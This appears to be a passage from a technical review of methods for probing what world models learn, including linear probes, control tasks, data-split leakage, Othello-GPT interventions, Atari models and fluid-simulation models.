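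The first statistic from Kutluozen and colleagues, reverse predictivity, is the R² of a linear map from the state to the latent. Klindt and colleagues also reported it for the two-joint arm. In the brightness example, reverse predictivity is 0.0001 for position, although the ordinary probe's R² is 1. A few state variables can't account for all the variance of a latent that spreads over many directions, so Kutluozen and colleagues also compute a ceiling, which for r variables is the share of variance in the latent's r largest principal directions.

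Another statistic, spectral concentration, measures how close those r leading directions are to being linear functions of the state, regardless of how much variance they carry. A third test fits a probe on images in one visual style and applies it to images in another.

These results depend on which variables the tester chooses. If the tester lists brightness as well as position, the example's latent becomes a perfect linear world model, with σ² = 0 and a reverse R² of 1. Position still supplies only 0.01 per cent of the variance, but this is visible only when position is scored separately, not in the total for the two variables.

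A simulation shows how training can produce either kind of latent. Kutluozen and colleagues passed two state variables through a fixed random nonlinear transformation and then through a small network. Even with random weights, a network about 100 units wide gave a probe R² close to 1. This high R² agrees with their result, derived from the theory of random features, that some weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions of the input will approximate almost any smooth target. Reverse R², however, levelled off at about 0.2.

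They then trained the network and a linear readout together to output the two variables. At a width of 1,024, the probe R² was 1.000 whether or not they penalised large weights. Reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. The penalty raises the loss for a readout weight as large as the example's 100, so training favours storing the state at a larger scale.

DINOv3 lies between the extremes. On the cartoon scenes, with the penalty chosen by cross-validation, its reverse R² was 0.19, about a third of its ceiling, compared with 0.02 for the untrained copy. The five other pretrained vision transformers in the study gave similar results. The largest DINOv3 model had a higher probe score than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26), so the probed features were easier to read out in the largest model but accounted for a smaller share of its variance.

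An untrained network can also have high reverse predictivity, so a high score alone is not evidence of learning. On dSprites, a set of still images of single simple shapes, the trained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.09 and its untrained copy had 0.61, although the trained model did better on the ordinary probe. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in such images, so they also account for much of the variation in the features of a random network that roughly copies its input. Even on the cartoon scenes, raw pixels shrunk to 32 × 32 reached 0.42 of their ceiling, more than any of the six transformers did with its standard summary vector. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat their tests as a way to rule out a linear world model, not to establish one.

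A probe fitted to DINOv3's features in one visual style still produced outputs that correlated with the true positions when applied to the other style, at 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other. But R² fell to −58.8, because the scale of the features had changed while the probe's weights stayed fixed. For the untrained network, whose features are much smaller, R² was around −20,000. Refitting only the scale of the output on half of the new images raised DINOv3's R² to 0.16 and 0.31.

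### Two rooms and a wall

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) examined a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a simulated arena in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. The planner reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. The predictor was probably not the cause, because its latent error 75 steps ahead was still only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moved, and the planner never ran the model beyond 25 steps.

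The encoder had also preserved the position. Singh fitted a ridge probe on 350 frames and tested it on 150 others, where it had an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 arena units. However, the correlation between latent distance and true distance was 0.43 overall and came almost entirely from short range. The mean latent distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.7 for those 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. A planner that minimises latent distance can therefore reduce it while moving away from a distant goal. In 26 of 37 failures at the longer range, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

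Small scale alone cannot explain the reversal, because in the brightness example the average latent distance always grows as the ball moves further, though very slowly. A latent made up of many wavy functions of position would behave more like the latent that shows the reversal. Nearby positions would give similar values, but once two positions were far enough apart for the waves to be out of step, moving them further apart would not increase the average latent distance. A linear probe could still combine the waves into a good estimate of position. This is only a possible explanation, since Singh makes no claim about the cause.

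Singh left the model unchanged and replaced only the planner's cost, in two ways. The first cost is the distance between positions decoded by the ridge probe, so the planner uses the probe's rescaling. The second comes from a small network trained on recorded episodes, without any positions, to predict how many steps separate two frames. The table gives success on 50 goals 100 steps away, for the reproduction and for the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released.

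| Planner's cost | Correlation with true distance | Cost across the wall, relative to same room | Success, reproduction | Success, released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% | 14% |
| Decoded position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% | 34% |

The first two columns of numbers are for the reproduction, where the learned cost worked best even though it tracked straight-line distance less closely than the probe did. Two points on opposite sides of the wall may be close together but many steps apart, and only the learned cost was higher for such pairs.

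On the released weights, the simpler repair, the linear probe, did better than the learned network. The network had been trained on latents of real frames, but the planner applied it to predicted ones. This raised its error by 3 per cent on the reproduction and by 74 per cent on the released weights, whose predictor was less accurate. Singh retrained the network on both kinds of latent, which reduced the increase to 11 per cent, and the 34 per cent in the table was measured after this retraining. The linear probe was less affected by inaccurate predictions.

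The evidence comes from one environment and one training run per set of weights. However, Singh's rank correlation for distances, 0.42 with the released weights, is close to the 0.41 that Hu and colleagues found independently for LeWorldModel on the same task. Across four sets of weights, long-range success rose with the rank correlation, from 14 per cent at 0.42 to 80 per cent at 0.87. The weights with better distances came from a training setup that differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show why the other weights had worse distances.

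### When rescaling does no harm

A probe should rescale features if it is only testing whether the latent contains a quantity. The scale of a feature is as arbitrary as a choice of units, and a file of positions holds the same information in kilometres as in millimetres.

Amplification can't create a signal either. Suppose the second number in the example were 0.01x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weight of 100 would amplify the noise as much as the position, and the best possible R² would be 0.5. With noise a tenth as large, it would be 0.99. Given enough data, an unpenalised probe measures how large a quantity's signal is relative to the variation the probe can't remove, so a high score is correct for a small signal with little noise.

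A small feature may also be important to the model. The predictor can multiply it by 100 as easily as a probe can. If the ball moves in and out of a shadow, the next frame's brightness depends on x, and a predictor that ignored x would make large latent errors. This would be true even though position still supplied only 0.01 per cent of the squared distance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based statistics undervalue such features, as well as quantities that a model encodes faithfully along a curve. To find out whether the model uses a small feature, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering that coordinate and seeing whether the forecast changes.

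The defence supports a fairly weak claim, though. On the cartoon scenes, a linear probe on the raw 32 × 32 pixels scored an R² of 0.995, higher than a probe on any of the six pretrained transformers. The positions were present in the pixels without any model having learned anything.

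## Telling a learned state from a memorised correlation

Easily readable pixels are only one reason a probe can score well on a model that has learned no state. The table lists five such reasons, each with a control that tests for it.

| Why a probe may succeed without a learned state | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe memorises the answers while being fitted | Fit the same probe to random labels |
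| The input already shows the quantity plainly | Probe the raw pixels and an untrained copy of the model |
| The quantity correlates with something else in the data | Test on cases where the two come apart |
| Near-copies of the test frames are in the fitting data | Keep each episode on one side of the split |
| The model's training included the probed quantity | Compare with a model trained without it |

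None of these controls shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers edit the latent and watch the output.

### Random labels and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by identifying each word and using its memorised tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

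Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight squares in a row, and the latent is the number of its square. The real task is to say whether the ball is in the left or the right half. For the control task, each square is labelled by a coin toss, giving L, R, R, L, R, L, L, R, and every frame takes the label of the ball's square. A simple probe that can only cut the row at one point scores 100 per cent on the real task. On the control task, its best cut gets five of the eight squares right, or 62.5 per cent. The difference between the two scores, its selectivity, is 37.5 points. A larger probe could memorise a label for each square and score 100 per cent on both tasks, as it could on any other labelling, so its selectivity would be 0.

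In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

A probe can have low selectivity even when the latent contains the state. If the latent had eight numbers, with a 1 for the ball's square and 0 for the others, even a linear probe could learn any assignment of labels to squares, so its selectivity would be 0 although the latent records the position perfectly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a language model. Its probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.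 The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the information a random task requires.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the latents. A probe that has to memorise a lot needs a longer message, even if its accuracy is high.

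The random labels also have to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state from one point in a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control therefore gives all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. In a world model, the time since the start of an episode is a similar shortcut. If every clip starts with a ball dropped from the same height, a probe can predict the ball's current height from the elapsed time.

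Shuffling the labels of all frames independently is a weaker control. Nothing can then predict the labels of the test frames, so even a very large probe scores at chance. This gives a floor for the score but does not measure how much the probe can memorise. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used this kind of control for the cart and pole. They fitted the control probe to the simulator's true state, so its error was the same for every model they compared.

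### Pixels and untrained networks

If a probe does as well on raw pixels as on the latents, its score is not evidence that the model learned anything. An untrained copy of the model is a second baseline, because a linear probe can sometimes read the state from a network with random weights, as it did in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues.

An untrained baseline can also make a trained model look worse than it is. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and fitted a linear probe to the result. The probe scored 96.3 per cent on parts of speech, against 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second trained layer, so training seemed to add almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. They attribute this to the probe on the untrained network relying more on recognising individual words, which were harder to identify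 in the trained layer.

### Correlated quantities

In Pong, a good player keeps the paddle level with the ball. If the two positions have a correlation of 0.9, a probe for the ball's position will reach an R² of 0.81 on a latent that stores only the paddle's position. Fitting a probe that predicts the ball's position from the true paddle position alone would show how much of the score the correlation can explain.

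Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, ran this check on the released LeWorldModel weights. On the block-pushing task, the true positions alone predicted the block's velocity with an R² of 0.077, so a probe on the latents would need a higher R² to be evidence that they encode velocity. Its R² was about zero, even with three frames. This is strange because the same latents gave positions with an R² of about 0.94 or higher, and a linear probe could have used those positions to predict velocity as the baseline did. The velocity probes may have been poorly fitted.

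A more direct test uses pairs of cases that match in the correlated quantity but differ in the quantity of interest. Zhang and colleagues started the block-pushing simulator twice from the same positions with opposite velocities. The true futures moved more than 230 pixels apart, but the model's predicted futures separated by less than 1 per cent of that amount, and in the right direction only 47.5 per cent of the time. However, the released task damps motion so heavily that objects do not coast, and they removed the damping only for this test. The model therefore had little chance to learn inertia from its training data.

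### Leakage between neighbouring frames

Consecutive frames of an episode look almost the same, and objects in them have almost the same velocity. If a random split puts one frame in the fitting set and the next in the test set, the probe can score well by matching the test frame to its neighbour. In an early version of their analysis, Zhang and colleagues split the data this way and got an R² of about 0.86 for velocity, but the result disappeared when they split by whole episodes.

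The risk is greater when latents identify the episode. In *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave each episode of a robot-arm task its own random background and trained LeWorldModel on the result. The latents then clustered by episode, and a two-layer probe's error for the gripper's position rose from 2.74 to 13.01 cm. They call this static collapse, because the encoder stores the unchanging background at the expense of the moving parts.

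Suppose 80 per cent of the variance in a cube's position comes from differences between episodes and the rest from movement within them. A probe could use the background to identify the episode and output the cube's average position in that episode. If each episode's frames were divided between the training and test sets, the probe would score an R² of 0.8 without detecting any movement. On new episodes, it would do no better than predicting the overall average.

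Leakage between training and test sets does not always raise a score much, and it can even lower it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a median R² of 0.986 when neighbouring positions in a sequence could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.976 when the test used entirely new sequences. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) pairs near-identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one example in the training set and its partner in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 0.56.

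Splitting by episode is easy if the recordings are long enough to supply several episodes. If one recording has to be used for both fitting and testing, testers can cut it at a single point in time, so that the two parts share near-copies only around the cut. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) does this for at most one of its sequences and keeps the others whole. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) splits its frames at random, 16,000 for fitting and 4,000 for testing, but acknowledges that its position probe therefore does not measure generalisation to new episodes.

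### Models trained on the probed quantity

*PhyLatent* adds several terms to LeWorldModel's training, one of which rewards latents from which a small network can predict the positions of the robot and the objects. On the cube task, a linear probe's R² rose from 0.744 for LeWorldModel to 0.874. The paper treats this as a measure of how readable the state is, not as independent validation, because training directly optimised for readability. A better test would probe for quantities that training did not supply, or check a property that readability alone does not guarantee, such as good latent distances. The Aux model that Hu and colleagues trained to reveal its state had almost perfect probe scores but hardly better latent distances.

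### The board inside an Othello model

The best-known attempt to go from probing to intervention used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. The model received only lists of moves, never the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before.

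Memorised games could not explain the model's low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then probed the model's layers for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained copy. The best two-layer probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained model and 25.4 per cent on the untrained one. They concluded that the model represents the board, but nonlinearly.

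"Emergent World Representations" tested whether the model used its representation of the Othello board by editing it. For a chosen disc, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity by gradient descent until the probe reported the opposite colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information and can partly undo the change. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when the unedited predictions were scored against the same edited boards.

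The edits also worked on boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, where the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the stronger result, because no game in the training data could have contained such a position.

#### Why the coding of the board mattered

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could recover the board state when discs were labelled "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) instead of black and white. Relabelling raised linear accuracy from about 75 to 99.6 per cent. They tested the probes on 1,000 games not used for fitting, so leakage cannot explain the result. Li and colleagues' original split was more prone to leakage because it divided the data by position instead of by game.

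A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If black is +1 and white is −1, a disc's colour is

c = m × t

Colour is the product of m and t, so a model that stores the two separately has all the information needed to work it out. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and if they are independent and each is equally often +1 and −1, colour has zero correlation with either. A two-layer probe can compute the product.

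Linear probes for black and white still reached 75 per cent, probably because they could tell which squares were empty. On average over a full game, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty. A probe that identified those and guessed the colour of the other 34 would get about 47 squares right, or 73 per cent. Li and colleagues' linear probe also scored 73 per cent on their untrained network, whose random weights presumably preserved information about which squares had already appeared in the list of moves.

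The same problem can arise with physical quantities. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that stores the square of the distance between two objects because Newton's law of gravitation uses the square. A linear probe for distance would then do worse than one for squared distance, so whether the representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the tester probes for.

The linear probes also simplified the intervention. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the model's activity at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

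Late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. It may have used a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square was surrounded by the right discs. But editing the model's internal board changed its moves in these positions, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. The internal board therefore affected the output, possibly alongside other computations.

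### IRIS and DIAMOND

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied similar methods to two models that generate frames of Atari games. IRIS compresses each frame into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens of the next frame. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise. Its network shrinks the image to a small bottleneck and then expands it, while skip connections carry detail past the bottleneck.

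Zhang probed IRIS's tokenizer and all ten transformer layers, and DIAMOND from its input through the bottleneck to its output. The true values, read from the console's memory, were the ball's two coordinates, the paddle's position and the score in Breakout, and the ball's coordinates and both paddles' positions in Pong. Zhang split 10,000 frames from each game into five parts and tested on each part in turn, but does not report whether all frames from an episode were kept in the same part.

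The table gives the R² for Breakout at each model's best layer.

| Source and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, two-layer | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, two-layer | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
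| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

Zhang concludes that both IRIS and DIAMOND represent the game state approximately linearly, because two-layer probes did only a little better than linear ones. The paper calls this difference the "selectivity gap", but selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense requires a control task, and the paper's measure has none. The conclusion also depends on the layer. At one of DIAMOND's decoder stages, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the two-layer probe scored 0.91. Linear probes did better in Pong, with an R² of 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

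The near-perfect scores for the paddle and the game score are not evidence of learning, because a probe on raw pixels gets them too. The ball is more interesting, since the pixel probe failed to find it. But that probe's R² of −1.31 means its squared error was more than twice the variance. With a strong enough penalty, it could have scored about 0 by guessing the average, so a score this low suggests overfitting. The untrained model's −1.14 for the paddle is equally suspicious, because the paddle can be decoded almost perfectly from the pixels. Zhang used a fixed ridge penalty of 1, and Kutluozen and colleagues found that this setting halved an untrained network's score. With tuned penalties, the baselines would probably be higher and the models' lead smaller.

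Even if the lead is real, it is weak evidence of learned dynamics. IRIS's tokenizer, which compresses individual frames, gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position on its own. Adding the transformer, which learns how frames follow one another, raised this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles motion, which probes on single frames can't fully evaluate, and the study did not probe for velocity.

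Zhang also intervened on IRIS, shifting its layer 5 activations along each probe's direction by increasing amounts and using KL divergence to measure how far the predicted next-token probabilities changed. The correlation between the size of the shift and the size of the change was about 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. At a shift of 40 units, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang takes the correlations as evidence that the model uses these representations, and the larger paddle effect as a sign that it relies more on the paddle.

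The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift in any direction that affects the output. Numbers spaced evenly from zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own squares, so many directions unrelated to the ball could produce a similarly high correlation. Shifting the activity by the same amounts in random directions would have tested this, but Zhang reports no such control. The paddle and ball results are also hard to compare, because a shift of 40 units might correspond to a large movement of the paddle but a small one of the ball.

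### What a successful intervention leaves unproved

The Othello experiments are more convincing because they tested a specific prediction about which moves should become legal. An equivalent test for Breakout would shift the ball's represented position by a known distance and measure whether the ball in the generated frame moved by that distance while the paddle and bricks stayed in place. Any change in the output would show that the edited activity affects what the model generates, but showing that the activity represents the ball's position requires the predicted change.

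Even a specific change in the output does not show that the model normally uses the edited direction, because a large edit can push the activity into a region that real inputs never reach, where the model may respond differently. The model may also have another route to the same output, as the late-game Othello results suggest. Because of such routes, a failed edit does not prove that a representation is unused. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed, possibly because later layers recovered the original board from information the edit had missed.

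A successful edit also leaves unknown whether the model would use the same state in a new task, which researchers have studied by fine-tuning Othello models. It does not show that the model has learned the dynamics either. In the copying predictor for the ball on a line, shifting the position in the latent by 2 m would shift the forecast by 2 m. The predictor uses the position, but it still predicts that the ball will stay where it is.

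## Physical quantities read from models of simulated fluids

The state of a fluid is a set of fields, such as pressure and velocity, with a value at every point in space, whereas a few numbers can describe the state of an Atari game. Models of simulated fluids usually receive these fields as input, so recovering the present pressure with a probe is weak evidence that a model has learned the dynamics. Researchers therefore probe for quantities that can't be read from any single point, such as the constants in a flow's governing equations or its total energy.

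Two studies from 2026 read physical quantities from models of simulated fluids, using simulations from the same public collection, *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024). *The Well* contains 15 terabytes of simulations in 16 datasets, from swimming particles to exploding stars. Each simulation is a sequence of snapshots on a regular grid. The files include every available state variable, so testers can calculate true values instead of labelling anything by hand.

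### Estimating the constants of a flow

Qu, Morel and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems*, compared four models by how well a readout could estimate two constants in each of three systems:

- Active matter consists of rod-like particles that push on the fluid around them. The constants are the strength of the push and the strength with which neighbouring particles align.
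- In shear flow, layers of fluid slide past each other. The Reynolds number compares inertia with viscosity, and the Schmidt number compares how fast momentum and matter spread.
- In Rayleigh–Bénard convection, a layer of fluid circulates because it is hot below and cold above. The Rayleigh number compares buoyancy with viscosity, and the Prandtl number compares how fast momentum and heat spread.

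The JEPA in the study encodes a sequence of frames and predicts the latent representation of the sequence that follows. VideoMAE hides the same patches in every frame and fills in the missing values. Qu and colleagues trained a separate JEPA and a separate VideoMAE on each system. DISCO takes a short clip, produces an evolution rule for it, and runs that rule forward. MPP predicts the values in the next frame from those in earlier frames.

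The readout differed among the four models. For the JEPA, VideoMAE and DISCO, Qu and colleagues froze the encoder and trained an attentive probe, which already adapts the features a good deal. MPP's pretraining had not included the three systems, so they fine-tuned all of its weights. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over the two constants.

| Model | Weights adjusted for the test | Active matter | Shear flow | Convection |
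|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Attentive probe only | 0.079 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| VideoMAE | Attentive probe only | 0.160 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| DISCO | Attentive probe only | 0.057 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| MPP | All | 0.230 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

The JEPA's error was lower than VideoMAE's on every system, by 51, 43 and 28 per cent. It also needed fewer labels. On shear flow, its error was 0.57 with a tenth of the labelled clips, while VideoMAE's was 0.98 with a tenth and 0.67 with all of them. If the constants were scaled to unit variance, an error of 0.98 is barely better than guessing the average, and the JEPA's lowest error, 0.38, corresponds to an R² of 0.62.

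Qu and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that predicting latents gives more physically informative representations than predicting pixels. The table supports this less clearly, because MPP, a pixel predictor, did better than the JEPA on convection. But MPP's scores give little evidence about its training objective, because adapting all its weights helped it and not having been pretrained on these systems hurt it. The JEPA and VideoMAE also differ in architecture, since the JEPA is a convolutional network and VideoMAE is a transformer. The comparison has no untrained encoder, so it doesn't show how much of each score came from pretraining and how much from the attentive probe.

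DISCO's low errors are easier to interpret. Its embedding is the output of a hypernetwork, which generates the settings of the network that moves the flow forward. Fluids with different Rayleigh numbers need different evolution rules, so the embedding must encode the difference for DISCO to forecast both. The Rayleigh number can therefore be read from a representation that the forecast depends on, which may not be true of a JEPA's latent.

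### Naming the viscosity without forecasting the flow

A constant can be easy to estimate without any knowledge of where the fluid will go. Take a two-dimensional flow that is slowly dying away. Its kinetic energy E falls at a rate set by the viscosity ν:

dE/dt = −2νZ

Here Z is the enstrophy, which measures the fluid's total swirling. Suppose Z is 5 and the energy drops from 1.000 to 0.996 in 0.04 units of time. Then ν = 0.004 / (0.04 × 2 × 5) = 0.01. The calculation needs only the total energy and enstrophy, not the positions of the vortices.

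In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) tested small models on flows of this kind. He fixed the study's criteria before opening the test data. He fitted linear probes to predict the logarithm of the viscosity from the latents of two consecutive frames.

| Model | R² for log viscosity |
|---|---|
| JEPA trained on the real flow | 0.46 |
| Untrained network | 0.48 |
| JEPA trained on made-up linear dynamics | 0.52 |
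| Static model | 0.70 |
| Model that predicts the velocity field | 0.71 |

The static model learned only to give shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of a single frame the same latent, and its training included no sequences of frames. A probe still estimated viscosity much better from its latents than from the JEPA's. Viscosity smooths away fine detail, so a single frame probably contains a good deal of information about it.

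The JEPA in this experiment may not have been strong. Its prediction loss was 60 per cent of the loss from copying the present frame, and was still falling slowly when training ended. The velocity predictor's loss was 3.5 per cent of its own copying baseline. Modgil also used linear probes and 64 × 64 flows, so these results don't show that the JEPA of Qu and colleagues failed to learn dynamics. They do show that estimating a constant is weak evidence that a model has learned dynamics unless an untrained network and a static model do worse.

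Conversely, the constants can be easy to read from a model's latents even when the latents are hard to forecast with. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PDE-JEPA*, trained JEPAs on families of equations in which constants such as viscosity vary between simulations. Probes recovered the constants and the local state better from these latents than from latents trained by reconstruction. But when the researchers added a predictor and ran it forward, the relative error on a swirling flow was 0.086, compared with 0.059 for LNS, an earlier solver with a reconstruction-trained latent. On two-dimensional waves, the errors were 0.363 and 0.354. With constants outside the training range, the JEPA did better than LNS on the waves (0.502 against 0.610) and about as well on the swirling flow.

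Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the latent's path through time. On the swirling flow, the real fields changed direction by an average of 31.3 degrees from one step to the next, while the latents turned by 60.5 degrees, a zigzag path that is hard to predict. They kept the encoder frozen and added a small correction layer, trained mainly to make the latent's turns match those of the real fields. The forecast error fell from 0.086 to 0.040. Because the encoder was frozen, the gain came from rearranging information it had already extracted.

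They also tested more directly whether a model had learned the effect of a constant. They started two forecasts from the same state, changed only the constant, and compared the difference between the forecasts with the difference between two numerical solutions. On the swirling flow, the two differences had a cosine similarity of 0.63, where 1 means they point the same way. The predictor got the effect of viscosity partly wrong even though it had received the true value as an input. A predictor with a separate term for the effect of each constant raised the similarity to 0.71 on the swirling flow, and from 0.96 to 0.99 on the waves.

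### PhyIP's fixed readout

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, probed for a quantity that changes as the flow evolves, and wanted a readout too simple to learn the physics itself. Their protocol is called PhyIP, for Non-Invasive Physical Probe:

1. Train a network to predict the next state of a simulation, then freeze it.
2. Take the activity h of an internal layer at time t and fit a linear map to the quantity at the next time step, ŝ(t+1) = Wh(t) + b. The same W has to serve at every time step.
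3. Score the probe on simulations outside the training conditions.
4. Give a symbolic regression program the true physical variables and the probe's outputs, and let it search for a short formula that connects them. Test the formula on the new simulations too.

For fluids, the quantity was the total internal energy, roughly the heat content of the gas. The probe applied the same weights to the latent at every grid location and summed the results. A network that predicts the next state must compute an update at some point, and the hope is that the probe can recover the energy from that update.

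### An error bound and the direction in which it works

Internò and colleagues support the protocol with an upper bound on the probe's error:

E|W\*h − Δs|² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

The left side is the mean squared error when the probe W\* reads Δs, the change in the quantity over one step. On the right, ε is the model's mean squared forecast error, and C₁ depends on how steeply the quantity responds to the state. K is the quantity's curvature, or how much that response varies between states, and Var(x) is the spread of the states. The last term shrinks with the fourth power of the time step Δt.

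Curvature matters because one fixed probe has to use an average response. A push to the right raises the kinetic energy of a ball moving right and lowers that of a ball moving left. If balls move both ways equally often, the average response is zero and the fixed probe detects no signal. For a quantity linear in the state, such as momentum, the response is the same everywhere and K is zero.

Because the bound is an upper limit on the probe's error, the probe must do well if the forecast error, the curvature and the time step are all small. If the probe does badly, at least one of the three is large. Internò and colleagues also write that the probe fails if the model fails to predict the dynamics, but this doesn't follow, because the probe's error can be small even when the upper bound is large. For the same reason, the bound doesn't imply that a model with a successful probe can forecast.

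Modgil's experiments include a counterexample to the stronger claim. He trained velocity predictors with and without VICReg, a training term meant to prevent collapse. Adding it made the predictions about 20 times worse, but R² for the logarithm of enstrophy fell only from 0.941 to 0.937.

Even the permitted inference depends on a strong assumption. The derivation treats the forecast as the present state plus an update g(h), and it replaces g(h) with a linear approximation around h = 0. It counts the approximation's error as part of ε, but if g is strongly nonlinear, that error can be large even when the forecast is perfect. For example, suppose a model forecasts a ball's position perfectly with the update h³, where h follows a standard Gaussian. The forecast error and the curvature are both zero, so the bound implies that a linear probe can recover the displacement perfectly, yet the best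 one would have an R² of only 0.6. The guarantee therefore holds only if the network already decodes its update almost linearly, which is close to what the probe is meant to test.

The bound also applies to the change in a quantity, but step 2 fits the probe to the quantity's next value. Over a short time step, the next value is close to the current one.

### Forecast errors and probe errors

Internò and colleagues tested four architectures on three of The Well's datasets. Two were U-Nets, which shrink the fields to a coarse bottleneck and expand them again. One was a classic U-Net and the other used newer ConvNeXt blocks. The third architecture, the Fourier neural operator (FNO), works on the spatial frequencies of the fields, and the fourth, TFNO, is a compressed version of it. The researchers probed the bottleneck of the U-Nets and the final frequency block of the other two.

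The turbulent layer is a boundary where cold and hot gas mix and cool. The red supergiant is the churning outer envelope of a large star. Probe error is the average percentage by which the probe's estimate differed from the true energy.

| Model | Turbulent layer: forecast error | Turbulent layer: probe error | Supergiant: forecast error | Supergiant: probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt U-Net | 0.20 | 36.9% | 0.02 | 18.2% |
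| Classic U-Net | 0.26 | 42.3% | 0.09 | 25.6% |
| FNO | 0.49 | 76.0% | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| TFNO | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.04 | 92.5% |

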